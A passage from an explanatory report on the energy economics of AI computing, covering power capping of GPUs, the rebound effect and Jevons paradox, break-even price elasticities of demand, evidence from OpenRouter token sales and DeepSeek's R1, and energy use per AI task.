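| 20-fold | 69% | 48% | 10% | 33% |
| 53-fold | 50% | 25% | 5% | 33% |

The threshold depends strongly on electricity's starting share of the total cost. At European industrial prices, that share is 12 per cent, and the hardware cost, C, has to fall only 3.7-fold. A company planning a new site could build less power and cooling equipment if it used slower chips, so the relevant share may be the fifth of total cost that rises with power use. C then has to fall only twofold. Once the site is built, the company has already paid for that equipment, so only the electricity bill counts.

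NVIDIA's chip prices have risen faster than the chips' power ratings. Buyers therefore pay more per watt of rated power, which gives them more reason to run the chips hard.

### What the simple model leaves out

Some of a chip's power doesn't depend on its speed, which the formula ignores. Current leaks at any speed, and memory runs on its own clock. Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era*, tested 16 H100 and 16 H200 GPUs under power limits from 200 to 700 watts. The memory clock stayed the same at every limit. Memory drew up to about 120 watts on the H100 and 220 on the H200, which leaves little power for arithmetic under a tight limit.

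Epoch AI estimates that GPUs account for only about 41 per cent of a frontier data centre's power at peak load. For each watt the GPUs use, other processors, links and the rest of the server use another 0.53 watts. Network switches and other machines add 14 per cent to the servers' power, and cooling and electrical losses add 40 per cent to that combined total.

This constant power sets a lower limit on the best speed. If S is the power that stays on regardless of the speed f, each operation uses S/f + kf² of electricity, which is lowest when f³ = S/(2k). Below that speed, slowing down further adds more electricity from the constant power than it saves on the chip, so an operator would not run slower even if the hardware were free.

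Epoch AI's ratios allow a rough estimate of this effect. Suppose the GPUs follow the simple model, cooling and electrical losses shrink in proportion to the load, and all the other computing equipment draws constant power. Running the GPUs at half speed then saves no energy per operation. Energy per operation is lowest at about 72 per cent of maximum speed, where it is 11 per cent lower than at full speed. This estimate is pessimistic, because servers and switches can also save some power when their load falls, but the saving is far smaller than the 75 per cent that the simple model gives at half speed.

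Voltage may also fall more slowly than speed. *Wattlytics* (2026), a web tool for comparing the ownership costs of GPU clusters, models a GPU's power as a baseline plus a part that grows linearly at low clock frequencies and quadratically at higher ones. If power grew only with the square of speed, running GPUs more slowly would not save money until electricity reached half the total cost, which would require C to fall 13-fold.

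Users' time is also missing. Two chips at half speed can do as much work in a day as one at full speed, but each person waits longer for a reply, and a training run takes longer unless its developer can spread it over more chips. A company that could sell every hour of its chips' time should also count the revenue it loses by slowing them down. By the Carnegie figures, that revenue is roughly 40 times the electricity bill.

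### What happens when operators slow chips down

Operators can slow a GPU by capping its power. The GPU's control software then lowers the clock speed whenever the chip would otherwise exceed the cap. *AI Application Benchmarking* (2026), from a supercomputing centre in Erlangen, Germany, measured how fast GPUs ran AI models under different caps. The table compares the results for generating text with Llama 3 8B, a small language model, with the simple model's prediction that speed is proportional to the cube root of power. The last column assumes that the H100 draws as much power as the cap allows.

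| Power cap | Predicted speed | H100 speed | H200 speed | H100 energy per unit of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 W | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 600 W | 95% | 98% | 95% | 87% |
| 500 W | 89% | 93% | 85% | 77% |
| 400 W | 83% | 84% | 75% | 68% |
| 300 W | 75% | 67% | 52% | 64% |
| 200 W | 66% | 36% | 24% | 80% |

The simple model predicts the H100's speed well down to 400 watts. Below that, speed drops much faster than predicted, as would be expected if much of the power is constant. The H100 was most efficient at 300 or 400 watts, depending on the task, and the H200 was usually most efficient at 400.

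These numbers give a rough estimate of when a power cap would save money. If electricity is 7 per cent of the cost and all of it scales with the GPU's power, capping an H100 at 400 watts saves about a third of the energy per unit of text. But it raises the cost of each unit by 16 per cent, because the same hardware produces a sixth less. Hardware would have to become about eight times cheaper for the cap to break even. A 600-watt cap barely slows the chip, so it would break even before hardware prices had halved. Both estimates are probably too favourable to capping, since an uncapped H100 may not draw its full 700 watts and the rest of the server keeps drawing power. The Erlangen group likewise warns that on expensive accelerators the lost output may outweigh a moderate gain in efficiency.

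Other measurements show savings of a similar size. *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (2026), a literature review, cites an experiment in which caps cut the energy used to run a 65-billion-parameter model by 22 to 24 per cent and its performance by 5 to 8 per cent. By the same arithmetic, hardware would have to be three to five times cheaper for those caps to save money. *The Joule Point* (2026) reports that the most efficient caps cut the GPU boards' energy use by a quarter to a third across twenty workloads.

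Some energy savings, however, barely slow the work, because the chip is waiting for memory anyway. Ma, Afzal and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode*, ran models of about four billion parameters on an H200. While producing short texts, or long ones for a single user, the chip drew less than 300 of its 700 watts, so a power cap had almost no effect. Fixing the clock at a lower frequency cut the energy of this work by up to 32 per cent and slowed it by less than 1 per cent. The software settings left the GPU idle between steps, which probably made the saving larger than it would be in a well-tuned commercial service. The saving was also limited, since a fivefold cut in clock frequency reduced power only about 1.5-fold.

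Lowering a GPU's power cap too far can also sharply increase energy use. In *Where Does the Energy Go?*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a server with two 600-watt Blackwell GPUs working through mathematics problems one at a time. A 400-watt cap did not change its speed. At 300 watts the server ran 3.1 times slower and used 2.5 times as much energy per unit of text, because the processors, fans and power supplies kept drawing nearly the same power for much longer. When the server handled several requests at once, 300 watts was the most efficient setting, by about 4 per cent.

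If a chip can be slowed without reducing its output, doing so saves money at any hardware price, but not much. A 32 per cent cut in the whole electricity bill would lower the total cost by about 2 per cent. The person who chooses the settings may not receive that saving. *The Joule Point* points out that prices unrelated to power use discourage power capping. A customer who rents a GPU by the hour pays the same whether it draws 400 watts or 700, and pays for more hours if the work takes longer.

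## How strongly must demand respond for total energy use to rise?

Cheaper AI hardware barely changes the energy used per operation until hardware is several times cheaper than it is now. Its effect on total energy use therefore depends on how many more operations people buy. Economists measure that response with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by 1 per cent. If hardware gets cheaper and nothing else changes, any elasticity above zero raises energy use. If chips also become more efficient, energy use rises only when the elasticity is above about 1.3 or about 0.7, depending on whose measurements of chip progress one uses.

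### From Jevons to Khazzoom and Brookes

Economists usually trace the idea that efficiency can raise energy use to William Stanley Jevons, an English economist who feared that Britain would exhaust its coal. In *The Coal Question* (1865), he called it "wholly a confusion of ideas" to think that using fuel economically would reduce consumption. *The Rebound Effect* (Sorrell, 2007), a review for the UK Energy Research Centre, describes Jevons's evidence from the Scottish iron industry. The coal needed to make a ton of iron fell to less than a third, and the industry's total coal use then rose tenfold, so iron output must have grown more than thirtyfold.

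Jevons also pointed to steam engines. Thomas Savery's early engine burned so much coal for the work it did that hardly anyone used it, so it added almost nothing to coal consumption. James Watt's more efficient engines spread through the coal mines, where they pumped out water and made coal cheaper. Steam engines also blew air into blast furnaces, which made iron, and therefore engines, cheaper. Railways then lowered the cost of moving both coal and iron.

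In that story, machines became more fuel-efficient and cheaper at the same time, so nobody can say how much of the extra coal use came from each change. The two effects are hard to separate for AI chips for the same reason.

The modern debate began in 1980, when the economist Daniel Khazzoom studied efficiency standards for household appliances. An efficient appliance costs less to run, so its owner may use it more. Len Brookes, another economist, argued that the same thing happens across a whole economy. In 1992 Harry Saunders gave the name "Khazzoom–Brookes postulate" to the claim that, if real energy prices stay fixed, efficiency gains raise energy use above what it would otherwise have been.

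The evidence for the postulate has never been strong. Sorrell's team reviewed more than 500 studies and reports and concluded that the theoretical arguments for it relied on stylised models and that the empirical evidence was indirect and ambiguous. They still thought the postulate deserved more serious attention than it had received.

### What counts as rebound

Stern (2020), in *How Large is the Economy-Wide Rebound Effect?*, writes the rebound effect as:

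**rebound = 1 − actual saving / potential saving**

The potential saving is the energy that better chips would save if nobody changed their behaviour. If the potential saving is 100 TWh and the actual saving is 60 TWh, the rebound is 40 per cent. A rebound of 100 per cent cancels the saving, and a larger one makes energy use higher than it would have been without the improvement. Economists call this last case backfire or the Jevons paradox.

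Writers on AI often treat the rebound effect and the Jevons paradox as the same thing. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, does this and uses Meta as an example. Meta found that its electricity demand for AI kept growing despite large efficiency gains, because those gains encouraged new uses. This is good evidence of some rebound, but it doesn't establish the rebound above 100 per cent that the Jevons paradox requires, since Meta's demand for AI would probably have grown anyway.

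Direct rebound is extra use of the thing that became more efficient, such as more driving in a car that needs less petrol. Sorrell puts it below 30 per cent for heating, cooling and driving in rich countries. Indirect rebound is extra energy use elsewhere, such as when the driver spends the money saved on a flight or a factory uses energy to make the new equipment. Economy-wide rebound is the sum of the two and includes the effects of lower energy prices and faster growth. Estimates of economy-wide rebound vary widely. Stern's survey includes one model of the American economy that puts it at 38 per cent and two studies that put it at around 100 per cent.

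For AI, direct rebound means more operations, which add to the electricity use of computers. Indirect rebound could be larger, but most of it would be energy used in factories, offices and lorries. *AI adoption induces divergent net energy changes across economic sectors* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that full adoption of AI would save a little energy in American commercial buildings and add much more in industry and transport. The estimated net increase is equivalent to about 630 TWh a year in all forms of energy, with a very wide range of about 150 to 1,200 TWh. For comparison, American data centres used 176 TWh of electricity in 2023. No rebound estimates specific to AI exist for these sectors, so the researchers used estimates from studies of other technologies.

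A price cut on an unchanged chip can raise energy use, but this is not strictly a rebound, because there is no potential saving to lose. In their working paper *The Rebound Effect*, Dimitropoulos and Sorrell (2006) criticise Khazzoom's definition of rebound for leaving out the cost of the appliance. Efficient equipment often costs more. In Britain, an efficient boiler cost £200 to £300 more than a conventional one. The higher price discourages people from buying more or larger equipment, so the rebound is smaller than the fuel saving alone would suggest. They name computing as an exception, because more efficient computers have long been cheaper as well. Rebound in computing should therefore be larger than the usual estimates.

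### A model with two prices

A simple model can treat the cost of hardware and the cost of electricity separately. The cost of one operation is:

**c = h + p × e**

Here h is the hardware cost per operation, including the building and everything else except electricity. The price of electricity is p, and e is the energy used per operation. Suppose that sellers pass on any change in cost to their customers, and that the elasticity η (the Greek letter eta) is the same at every price. Then:

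**operations bought = A × c^(−η)**

**total energy = e × A × c^(−η)**

The constant A stands for everything else that affects demand, such as incomes and what AI models can do. Halving the cost doubles the number of operations bought if η is 1, and increases it by 41 per cent if η is 0.5.

In a large American AI data centre, electricity is about 7 per cent of the cost. If the present cost of an operation is 1, then h = 0.93 and p × e = 0.07. Halving h lowers the cost to 0.465 + 0.07 = 0.535. If η is 1, people then buy 1/0.535 = 1.87 times as many operations. Each operation uses as much energy as before, so total energy use rises by 87 per cent.

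| Change | New cost per operation | Energy use, η = 0.5 | Energy use, η = 1 | Energy use, η = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware cost halves | 0.535 | +37% | +87% | +156% |
| Energy per operation halves | 0.965 | −49% | −48% | −47% |
| Both halve | 0.5 | −29% | 0% | +41% |

In the middle row, the response of demand has little effect on total energy use. Halving the energy per operation lowers the total cost by only 3.5 per cent, which is too little to attract many new buyers. The elasticity of demand would have to be about 19 to cancel the energy saving.

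For a small improvement in efficiency, direct rebound is roughly η times electricity's share of the cost. If that share is 7 per cent and η is 1.5, rebound is about 10 per cent. Fuel is a much larger share of the cost of driving a car, so the same elasticity would produce much more rebound. Even if electricity and the other costs that rise with power use make up a fifth of the cost of AI computing, halving the energy per operation would still cut energy use by 41 to 47 per cent.

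Cheaper hardware raises energy use whenever the elasticity of demand (η) is above zero, because it lowers the cost of an operation without reducing the energy used per operation (e). Hardware accounts for 93 per cent of the cost, so a 1 per cent fall in the hardware cost (h) lowers the cost of an operation by 0.93 per cent and raises energy use by 0.93 × η per cent.

This helps reconcile two of Sorrell's conclusions that seem to conflict when applied to AI. He expects little direct rebound from electronics, where electricity is a small part of the cost. But he also thinks backfire is most likely for general-purpose technologies such as the steam engine, especially at an early stage and when businesses adopt them. AI chips fit both descriptions. Saving electricity on them causes little rebound, but the fall in hardware costs that usually comes with it can greatly increase their use.

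Some evidence points to the same pattern in the economy as a whole. Sebastian Rausch and Hagen Schwerin fitted a growth model to American data from 1960 to 2011 and got an economy-wide rebound of 102 per cent. The falling price of energy-using equipment had outweighed the rise in energy prices. Stern considers their work probably the most credible of its kind, but notes that one can easily question whether they isolated an improvement in efficiency. Their model also implies that cheaper equipment leads to backfire whatever numbers one uses, so the direction of that effect is more an assumption than a finding.

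### The break-even elasticity

When hardware costs and energy per operation both fall, the result depends on which falls faster. Let G be the efficiency gain, the old energy per operation divided by the new. Let R be the cost reduction, the old cost per operation divided by the new. People buy R^η times as many operations, and each uses 1/G as much energy, so:

**new energy use / old energy use = R^η / G**

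Energy use falls if R^η is less than G. Taking logarithms of both sides gives the threshold:

**energy use falls only if η < ln G / ln R**

If cost and energy per operation both halve, G and R are both 2 and the threshold is 1. If cost per operation falls to a quarter while energy per operation halves, the threshold is ln 2 / ln 4, or 0.5.

Thresholds calculated from the historical record of AI chips vary widely depending on who measured it. Because electricity is such a small part of the cost, growth in operations per dollar of hardware approximates R well.

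| Chip measurements | Operations per joule, growth per year | Operations per dollar, growth per year | Threshold for η |
|---|---|---|---|
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, all NVIDIA data-centre GPUs | 55% | 41% | 1.3 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, fastest GPU of each year | 55% | 38% | 1.4 |
| Epoch AI, 2023 study | 26% | 39% | 0.7 |
| Epoch AI, 2024 energy trend with 2023 price trend | 40% | 39% | 1.0 |

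The last row mixes two samples of chips, so it is only a rough check.

If η were 1 and nothing else affected demand, energy use would fall by about 9 per cent a year, or 61 per cent over ten years, at the rates for all NVIDIA data-centre GPUs. At Epoch AI's 2023 rates, it would rise by about 10 per cent a year, reaching 2.7 times its starting level after ten years.

The few published elasticities for cloud computing do not establish whether demand would respond strongly enough for total energy use to rise. Hull and Sattath (2026), in *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use*, list estimates from about 0.5 to 1.2, all for general cloud services rather than AI. All of these estimates are below the threshold of 1.3, but some are below 0.7 and others are above it.

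The thresholds differ mostly because they rest on different trends in chip price relative to chip power. Faster chips improve performance per dollar and performance per watt equally, so the two measures diverge only when a chip's price and its rated power grow at different rates. NVIDIA's launch prices rose faster than its chips' rated power, which puts the threshold above 1. In Epoch AI's 2023 data, the price per watt fell by about 9 per cent a year, which puts the threshold below 1.

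The jump from ordinary circuits to tensor cores explains much of the gap between the two energy trends, but not the gap between the thresholds. It raised operations per joule and per dollar by the same factor. Removing it from the NVIDIA data raises the threshold to about 1.4, further from Epoch AI's figure.

Correcting the NVIDIA prices for inflation, at an assumed 2.5 per cent a year, would lower the threshold from 1.3 to 1.2, which explains a little of the difference. The wider mix of chips in Epoch AI's sample probably explains more. The NVIDIA data seem to better reflect what large AI companies have bought, but the price records are so patchy that the 1.3 figure is very uncertain.

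A sudden price cut would also lower the threshold. Suppose NVIDIA's chips improve at their historical rates for five years and competition further halves their price. The efficiency gain is the same as before, but the cost reduction is twice as large, so the threshold drops from 1.3 to 0.9. This case is the closest to a large fall in hardware prices, and the lower threshold makes higher energy use more likely.

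All these thresholds include only the effects of price and efficiency, but demand also grows because AI models improve and more people learn to use them. If demand at unchanged prices grows by a factor D over the same period, total energy use falls only if η is below (ln G − ln D) / ln R. With the NVIDIA rates, demand growth of 10 per cent a year lowers the threshold from 1.3 to 1.0. With Epoch AI's 2023 rates, it lowers the threshold from 0.7 to 0.4. If demand at unchanged prices grows faster than efficiency, total energy use rises even if the elasticity is zero.

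### When operators slow their chips

So far, the model holds e constant when hardware prices fall. But e changes once hardware is cheap enough that running chips more slowly saves money. If a chip's power rises with the cube of its speed, electricity then stays at a third of the total cost as hardware prices fall further.

Total electricity use is then proportional to total spending on computing. If η is below 1, a price cut reduces both, because purchases grow by a smaller factor than the price falls. An eightfold fall in the hardware price cuts both the energy and the cost of an operation fourfold. If η is 0.5, people buy twice as many operations and total energy use halves. If η is 1, total energy use stays the same, and if η is 1.5, it doubles.

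A price cut on the same chip can, in principle, save energy. But hardware costs must fall about 6.6-fold before it becomes worthwhile to run the chips more slowly. If η is 0.5, energy use would by then be 2.2 times what it was at the start. Hardware would have to become another ten times cheaper, or about 70 times cheaper in all, to bring energy use back to its original level.

At that price, the chips would run at less than half speed. In real machines, memory and other equipment draw constant power, which limits the saving to roughly 11 per cent. That is too little to offset a more than twofold rise in energy use. A data centre that already pays a high price for electricity would reach the turning point sooner, but constant power would limit its saving too.

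### When the budget is fixed

Some buyers decide how much to spend on computing, then buy as much as that sum allows. This is the same as an elasticity of exactly 1. Their energy use depends on three things:

**energy use = energy share × budget / electricity price**

Energy's share of the budget cannot exceed 100 per cent, so energy use cannot exceed the budget divided by the electricity price. Cheaper hardware moves a buyer towards this limit by freeing money for more machines and the power to run them.

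Epoch AI's one-gigawatt site uses about 7.1 TWh a year. If everything except electricity were free, the same budget would pay for about 102 TWh, or 14 times as much. But power and cooling equipment would still cost money even if chips were free. If costs that rise with power use are a fifth of the total, the same budget could support at most about five times present energy use.

Under a fixed budget, an efficiency gain alone lowers energy use because it reduces energy's share of spending. If hardware costs fall at the same rate as energy per operation, that share and total energy use stay constant, which is why the last row of the first table has a zero. A fixed budget limits how far cheaper hardware can raise energy use, but the increase can still be large.

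Moving a fixed sum between different kinds of computing can also change energy use, as Hull and Sattath show with Bitcoin. Bitcoin miners earn rewards by solving puzzles whose answers have no other use. Some computer scientists have proposed replacing the puzzles with useful calculations, such as the matrix multiplications that AI models need. If people bought the same amount of these calculations as before, the change would save nearly all the electricity spent on mining. But the mining reward would subsidize the calculations and make them cheaper, so people would buy more.

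If electricity is the only cost and the reward is small compared with the market for useful computing, total electricity use rises when η is above about 1. The threshold is higher if hardware makes up a larger share of the cost of useful computing than of mining. For example, if electricity is 80 per cent of the cost of mining but 40 per cent of the cost of useful work, the threshold is about 2, because each dollar moved from mining to useful work buys half as much electricity. If the useful work ran in AI data centres where electricity is 7 per cent of the cost, the threshold would be above 11, and the switch would almost certainly save electricity.

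### Does the elasticity stay constant?

If elasticity were constant, the amount of computing people buy would grow without limit as the price approached zero. The straight-line demand curve that Hull and Sattath use for most of their calculations limits that amount. If η is 1 at the present price, free computing would only double the quantity bought. Elasticity also shrinks along this curve as the price falls.

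| Change | Demand curve | η = 0.5 now | η = 1 now | η = 1.5 now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware cost halves | Constant elasticity | +37% | +87% | +156% |
| Hardware cost halves | Straight line | +23% | +47% | +70% |
| Both halve | Constant elasticity | −29% | 0% | +41% |
| Both halve | Straight line | −38% | −25% | −13% |

If the demand curve is a straight line, cheaper hardware alone still raises energy use, though by less. If energy per operation falls too, the shape of the curve can reverse the answer, so that energy use falls even with an elasticity of 1.5 at today's price. An elasticity describes only the prices at which it was measured, so extrapolating it to hardware that costs a tenth as much is risky.

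Lighting is a useful comparison because records of its price and consumption span several centuries. Fouquet and Pearson (2012), in *The Long Run Demand for Lighting*, estimated how British demand for light responded to price and income from the mid-eighteenth century onwards. They measured light in lumen-hours so that candles and electric bulbs could be compared. They estimated one price elasticity for each 50-year window in the data, then calculated a value for each year by averaging the estimates from all the windows that included it.

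The price elasticity of demand for lighting was about 1.2 until the 1840s. It peaked at 1.7 in the 1860s, as gas lighting spread among the middle classes and kerosene lamps reached poorer households. It had fallen to 0.9 by the 1900s and was between about 0.4 and 0.8 for the rest of the century. The researchers suggest that very dim light is of limited use, but that better light let people work, study and socialise at night. Once these activities were common, cheaper light added less.

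The threshold formula fits this history reasonably well. In earlier data from Fouquet and Pearson, which Sorrell reproduces, lighting efficiency rose about 15-fold in the nineteenth century and 70-fold in the twentieth. The price of light fell even faster, partly because fuel became cheaper. The threshold comes to about 0.85 in both centuries. The elasticity was above the threshold for nearly all of the nineteenth century, and the energy used for lighting per person rose almost sixfold. The elasticity was below it in the twentieth century, when lighting energy per person grew by only about 12 per cent, although average income rose fivefold.

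Fouquet and Pearson say that these elasticities may be artefacts of their method. Their price of light includes fuel but not lamps, whereas most of the cost of AI is hardware. The history of lighting is therefore better evidence that elasticities change than of how large they are.

Stern discusses other research, which found that spending on light had been a constant share of national income for three centuries, as it would be if the price and income elasticities were both 1. But the decade-by-decade estimates suggest a long period of backfire followed by a long period of real savings, so a long-run average can mislead.

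When demand is close to saturated, greater efficiency can reduce total energy use, as it did for lighting in the United States. Lighting in homes and commercial buildings used 524 TWh in 2010, according to LightNOW's *DOE Report Characterizes Lighting Market* (2012). By 2020 it used 244 TWh, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *DOE Publishes New Lighting Market Characterization for Baseline Year 2020*. Efficient LED lamps had replaced many older ones, and people evidently did not want enough extra light to offset the savings.

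*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) argues that demand for AI computing does not saturate the way a household's demand for lamps does. A reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers, can use extra computing to check its work or explore more solutions. Users have a reason to buy more computing as long as it improves the result.

This is a good reason to doubt that demand for AI will soon level off as demand for lighting did. But demand can grow without limit and still have an elasticity below the threshold. With a constant elasticity of 0.5, every fourfold fall in cost doubles the number of operations, no matter how many operations people already use. If energy per operation also fell fourfold, total energy use would halve each time. Total energy use would rise in that case only if the extra computing were valuable enough for buyers to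 spend more in total as each operation got cheaper.

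## How strongly does demand for AI computing respond to price?

When a company that sells access to an AI model cuts its price by 1 per cent, it sells about 1.1 per cent more, according to the best available estimate. Most of the extra sales are probably taken from competitors, so total use rises by less. The response could be larger over several years, because firms need time to build products around cheaper AI, but nobody has measured it. The evidence therefore supports the view that cheaper hardware increases the use of AI, but it does not show whether use grows fast enough to outweigh gains in efficiency. For that to happen, use would have to rise by more than roughly 0.7 to 1.3 per cent for each 1 per cent fall in price.

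### Estimates from a marketplace for AI models

AI companies charge business customers by the token, a piece of text typically a little shorter than a word. OpenRouter is a marketplace where software developers buy tokens from hundreds of models through one account. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) used OpenRouter's public records to estimate how token sales respond to price.

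The researchers studied open models, which anyone can download and run, because several companies sell access to the same open model at different prices. Those price differences do not reflect the quality of the model. Comparing expensive models with cheap ones would be misleading, because expensive models are usually better. Each of the 32,539 observations gives the number of tokens that one company sold of one model on one day.

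| What the estimate holds constant | Price elasticity |
|---|---|
| Date and service features, such as speed | 0.55 |
| Date, service features and model | 1.08 |
| Service features, the seller of each model, and each day's demand for that model | 1.11 |

The estimate of 0.55 is probably too low, because customers buy many tokens from some expensive models for their quality. The estimate of 1.11 relies only on changes in one seller's price relative to others selling the same model. Its margin of error runs from about 0.7 to 1.5, which covers the whole range of thresholds. Some of the measured response also comes from OpenRouter's software, which picks a seller partly on price when customers do not choose one. The estimates for general cloud services that Hull and Sattath list, from about 0.5 to 1.2, are no more conclusive.

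Demirer and colleagues compare their estimates of price elasticity with a threshold of 1, above which total spending rises when the price falls. The same threshold applies to total energy use if cost and energy per token fall in the same proportion, as they do when better software halves the operations needed for the same answer.

### Switching suppliers and using more AI

Suppose ten companies sell the same model and each has a tenth of the market. One of them cuts its price by 10 per cent and sells 11 per cent more tokens. If four-fifths of the extra tokens go to customers who switched from the other nine, only a fifth are new use. If all ten companies cut their prices by 10 per cent, customers have no reason to switch, and total use rises by only about 2 per cent. The elasticity is then about 0.2 for the whole market, compared with 1.1 for a company that cuts its price alone.

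The four-fifths figure is invented, and nobody knows the real one. But Demirer and colleagues also expect the market-wide elasticity to be much smaller than their estimate, and they conclude that the Jevons paradox is unlikely in the short run.

The researchers have good reason to leave the long-run response open, because customers who are slow to react to daily prices may still react strongly to several years of price cuts. Companies that sell the same open model offer nearly the same product, so if customers compared prices every day, a small price cut would win a seller most of the market. An elasticity of 1.1 suggests that most customers don't compare prices that often. In the researchers' data from Microsoft's cloud service, about half of firms used only one model in a given month, and most of the others relied on a single model for more than 90 per cent of their use.

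*Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a lower price can also bring in work that was not worth doing before. For example, an insurer that gains 2 cents from each document an AI model checks would buy no checks at 5 cents each, but at 1 cent it might check every document it has. Daily sales data from before the price drop would not show this potential demand, because the insurer was not yet a customer.

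### Better models also increase use

One could try to estimate the long-run elasticity by comparing prices and sales over several years. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) reports that OpenRouter's volume rose from 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026, or about 35-fold a year, and that the price of a given level of model quality fell by about 70 per cent a year. If the falling price explained all of the growth, the elasticity would be about 3, far above any of the direct estimates.

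But demand would have grown even at constant prices, because models improved and more people learned to use them. A single series of prices and sales is not enough to separate the effect of price from these other changes, which economists call an identification problem. To produce the growth OpenRouter recorded, demand at constant prices must have grown about 19-fold a year if the elasticity was 0.5, about tenfold if it was 1, and about sixfold if it was 1.5. The sales figures fit all three cases equally well. OpenRouter's own growing popularity may explain part of the increase, although Zhang and colleagues note that its volume grew no faster than the number of tokens Google processes across all its products.

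Buyers appear to care a great deal about quality. Demirer and colleagues find that the average price OpenRouter's customers paid barely changed in 2025, staying near $1 per million input tokens and between about $2 and $4 per million output tokens, while sales kept growing. Zhang and colleagues find that a leading model loses half its share of revenue within about twelve weeks. Newer models from other companies take four-fifths of the lost share, and price competition explains almost none of the loss.

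Some tasks may have to wait for a model that can do them. OpenRouter proposes, in a study quoted in whoisnnamdi's *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, that customers try each new model on problems that earlier ones could not solve, and tend to stay with the first that succeeds. Cutting the price of the older models would not have brought in this work.

Price does seem to have mattered for Grok Code Fast 1, a cheap programming model that xAI released in August 2025 and gave away for a time. Demirer and colleagues found that most major releases had no visible effect on OpenRouter's total volume, but this one did, and it did not immediately take customers from other models. This is consistent with a very low price creating new use. But the model was also fast and good at programming, and some of its users may have been new to OpenRouter, so even this case does not isolate the effect of price.

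The identification problem also makes it hard to explain the 50 per cent rise in the electricity use of AI-focused data centres in 2025. Suppose the average cost of an operation fell by a factor of 1.4 that year, roughly the long-run rate for new chips. If the cost had stayed constant while efficiency improved as it did, electricity use would have grown by a factor of 1.5/1.4^η, where η is the elasticity. That is a rise of 27 per cent if η is 0.5 and 7 per cent if η is 1. Falling prices could therefore account for about half of the growth or for most of it.

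This calculation assumes that buyers can get all the computing they want at the going price, but they cannot when chips or power are scarce.

### DeepSeek's cheap model

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open reasoning model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on many tests and cost a small fraction as much to use. Investors worried that AI companies would need fewer chips, and NVIDIA's shares fell 17 per cent in one day. But Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, cited the Jevons paradox and predicted that cheaper AI would make its use soar.

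Investors who sold NVIDIA because they expected demand for chips to fall were wrong, at least about the following year. The largest technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expects that to rise by another 75 per cent in 2026.

It is less clear that Nadella was right about the cause. Demand for AI was already growing quickly before R1, and other companies released much better models in the same year. Nobody can observe how much these companies would have invested if DeepSeek had never released R1. Demirer and colleagues studied R1's arrival on Microsoft's cloud service, but they tracked the share of firms using each existing model, which measures switching between models, not total use.

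Customers did not settle permanently on the cheapest option. DeepSeek's share of OpenRouter's tokens peaked at about 20 per cent in mid-2025. Open models' combined share rose from about 25 per cent in January to 45 per cent in August, then fell to 25 per cent by December, largely because xAI's closed models were popular. Open models were still about 90 per cent cheaper at the time than closed models with similar test scores.

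R1 is also an imperfect test of cheaper hardware because DeepSeek got more out of the chips it had, which reduced the energy as well as the cost of a given result. Still, the sudden fall in the cost of AI coincided with a large rise in investment, which many investors had not expected.

### Energy per task

Software has recently reduced the energy used per AI task much faster than better chips have. The IEA estimates that energy per task has fallen at least tenfold a year, and in Google's case 33-fold, while the energy efficiency of leading chips has improved by 30 to 40 per cent a year.

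Some of these savings come from training smaller models to do what larger ones did. Spencer and Singh cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of language-model performance halves about every eight months. Operators also save energy by storing results for reuse and by using small models for tasks that do not need large ones.

Other estimates for ordinary text requests are close to Google's 0.24 watt-hours. OpenAI puts the average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours. A Microsoft study, *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, puts the median for large, well-run services at 0.31 watt-hours, with half of its estimates between 0.16 and 0.60. It also finds that some prominent public estimates are 4 to 20 times too high because they assume less efficient conditions than large services achieve.

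The cost of AI has fallen at a similar pace. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science fell much faster than the average, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later, a 750-fold drop.

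Chips have improved by only about 40 per cent a year in operations per dollar, so most of a 13-fold fall in price must come from better software and from sellers accepting lower prices. Software improvements increase total energy use only if the elasticity of demand for tasks is above 1. If it were 0.8, a tenfold software improvement would increase the number of tasks about 6.3-fold and cut total energy use by 37 per cent. If it were 1.2, the same improvement would increase the number of tasks about 16-fold and raise total energy use by 58 per cent.

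These figures are for a fixed kind of task, but people are moving to tasks that need far more energy. The table gives the IEA's estimates of the energy that GPUs alone use.

| Task | Energy | Compared with a plain text answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text answer, medium-sized model | 0.05 Wh | 1 |
| Plain text answer, larger model | 0.31 Wh | 6 |
| Agent task without reasoning | 1.14 Wh | 23 |
| Text answer with reasoning | 7.6 Wh | 150 |
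| Agent task with reasoning | 50 Wh | 1,000 |

All the rows except the one for the larger model use the same 70-billion-parameter model, a slimmed-down version of DeepSeek's R1. The IEA took the figures for text answers from the AI Energy Score project, which tests open models under standard conditions. Fortune (2025) reports the same results for this model: 50 watt-hours per 1,000 prompts with reasoning turned off and 7,626 with it on. The IEA estimated the agent figures by assuming four to six calls to the model per task, so they are rough.

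This model is also an extreme case. Reasoning raised its energy use 150-fold, compared with an average of about 30-fold across the 40 models that the project tested. The Microsoft study likewise estimates that long reasoning and agent requests need more than ten times as much energy as ordinary ones. A commercial service would probably use less energy than the IEA's figures suggest, but the difference between a short answer and an agent task would still be large.

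The range may help explain why individual AI companies are seeking tens of gigawatts of capacity. Even at one watt-hour each, ten billion text queries a day, four times as many as ChatGPT received in mid-2025, would draw an average of only about 0.4 gigawatts. Spencer and Singh conclude that most of the planned capacity must be for other work, such as training, video, agents or business uses that do not appear in public figures.

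Agents could plausibly fill much of the gap. At 50 watt-hours each, ten billion agent tasks a day would use about 183 TWh a year on GPUs alone, more than all AI-focused data centres used in 2025.

### How people use the savings

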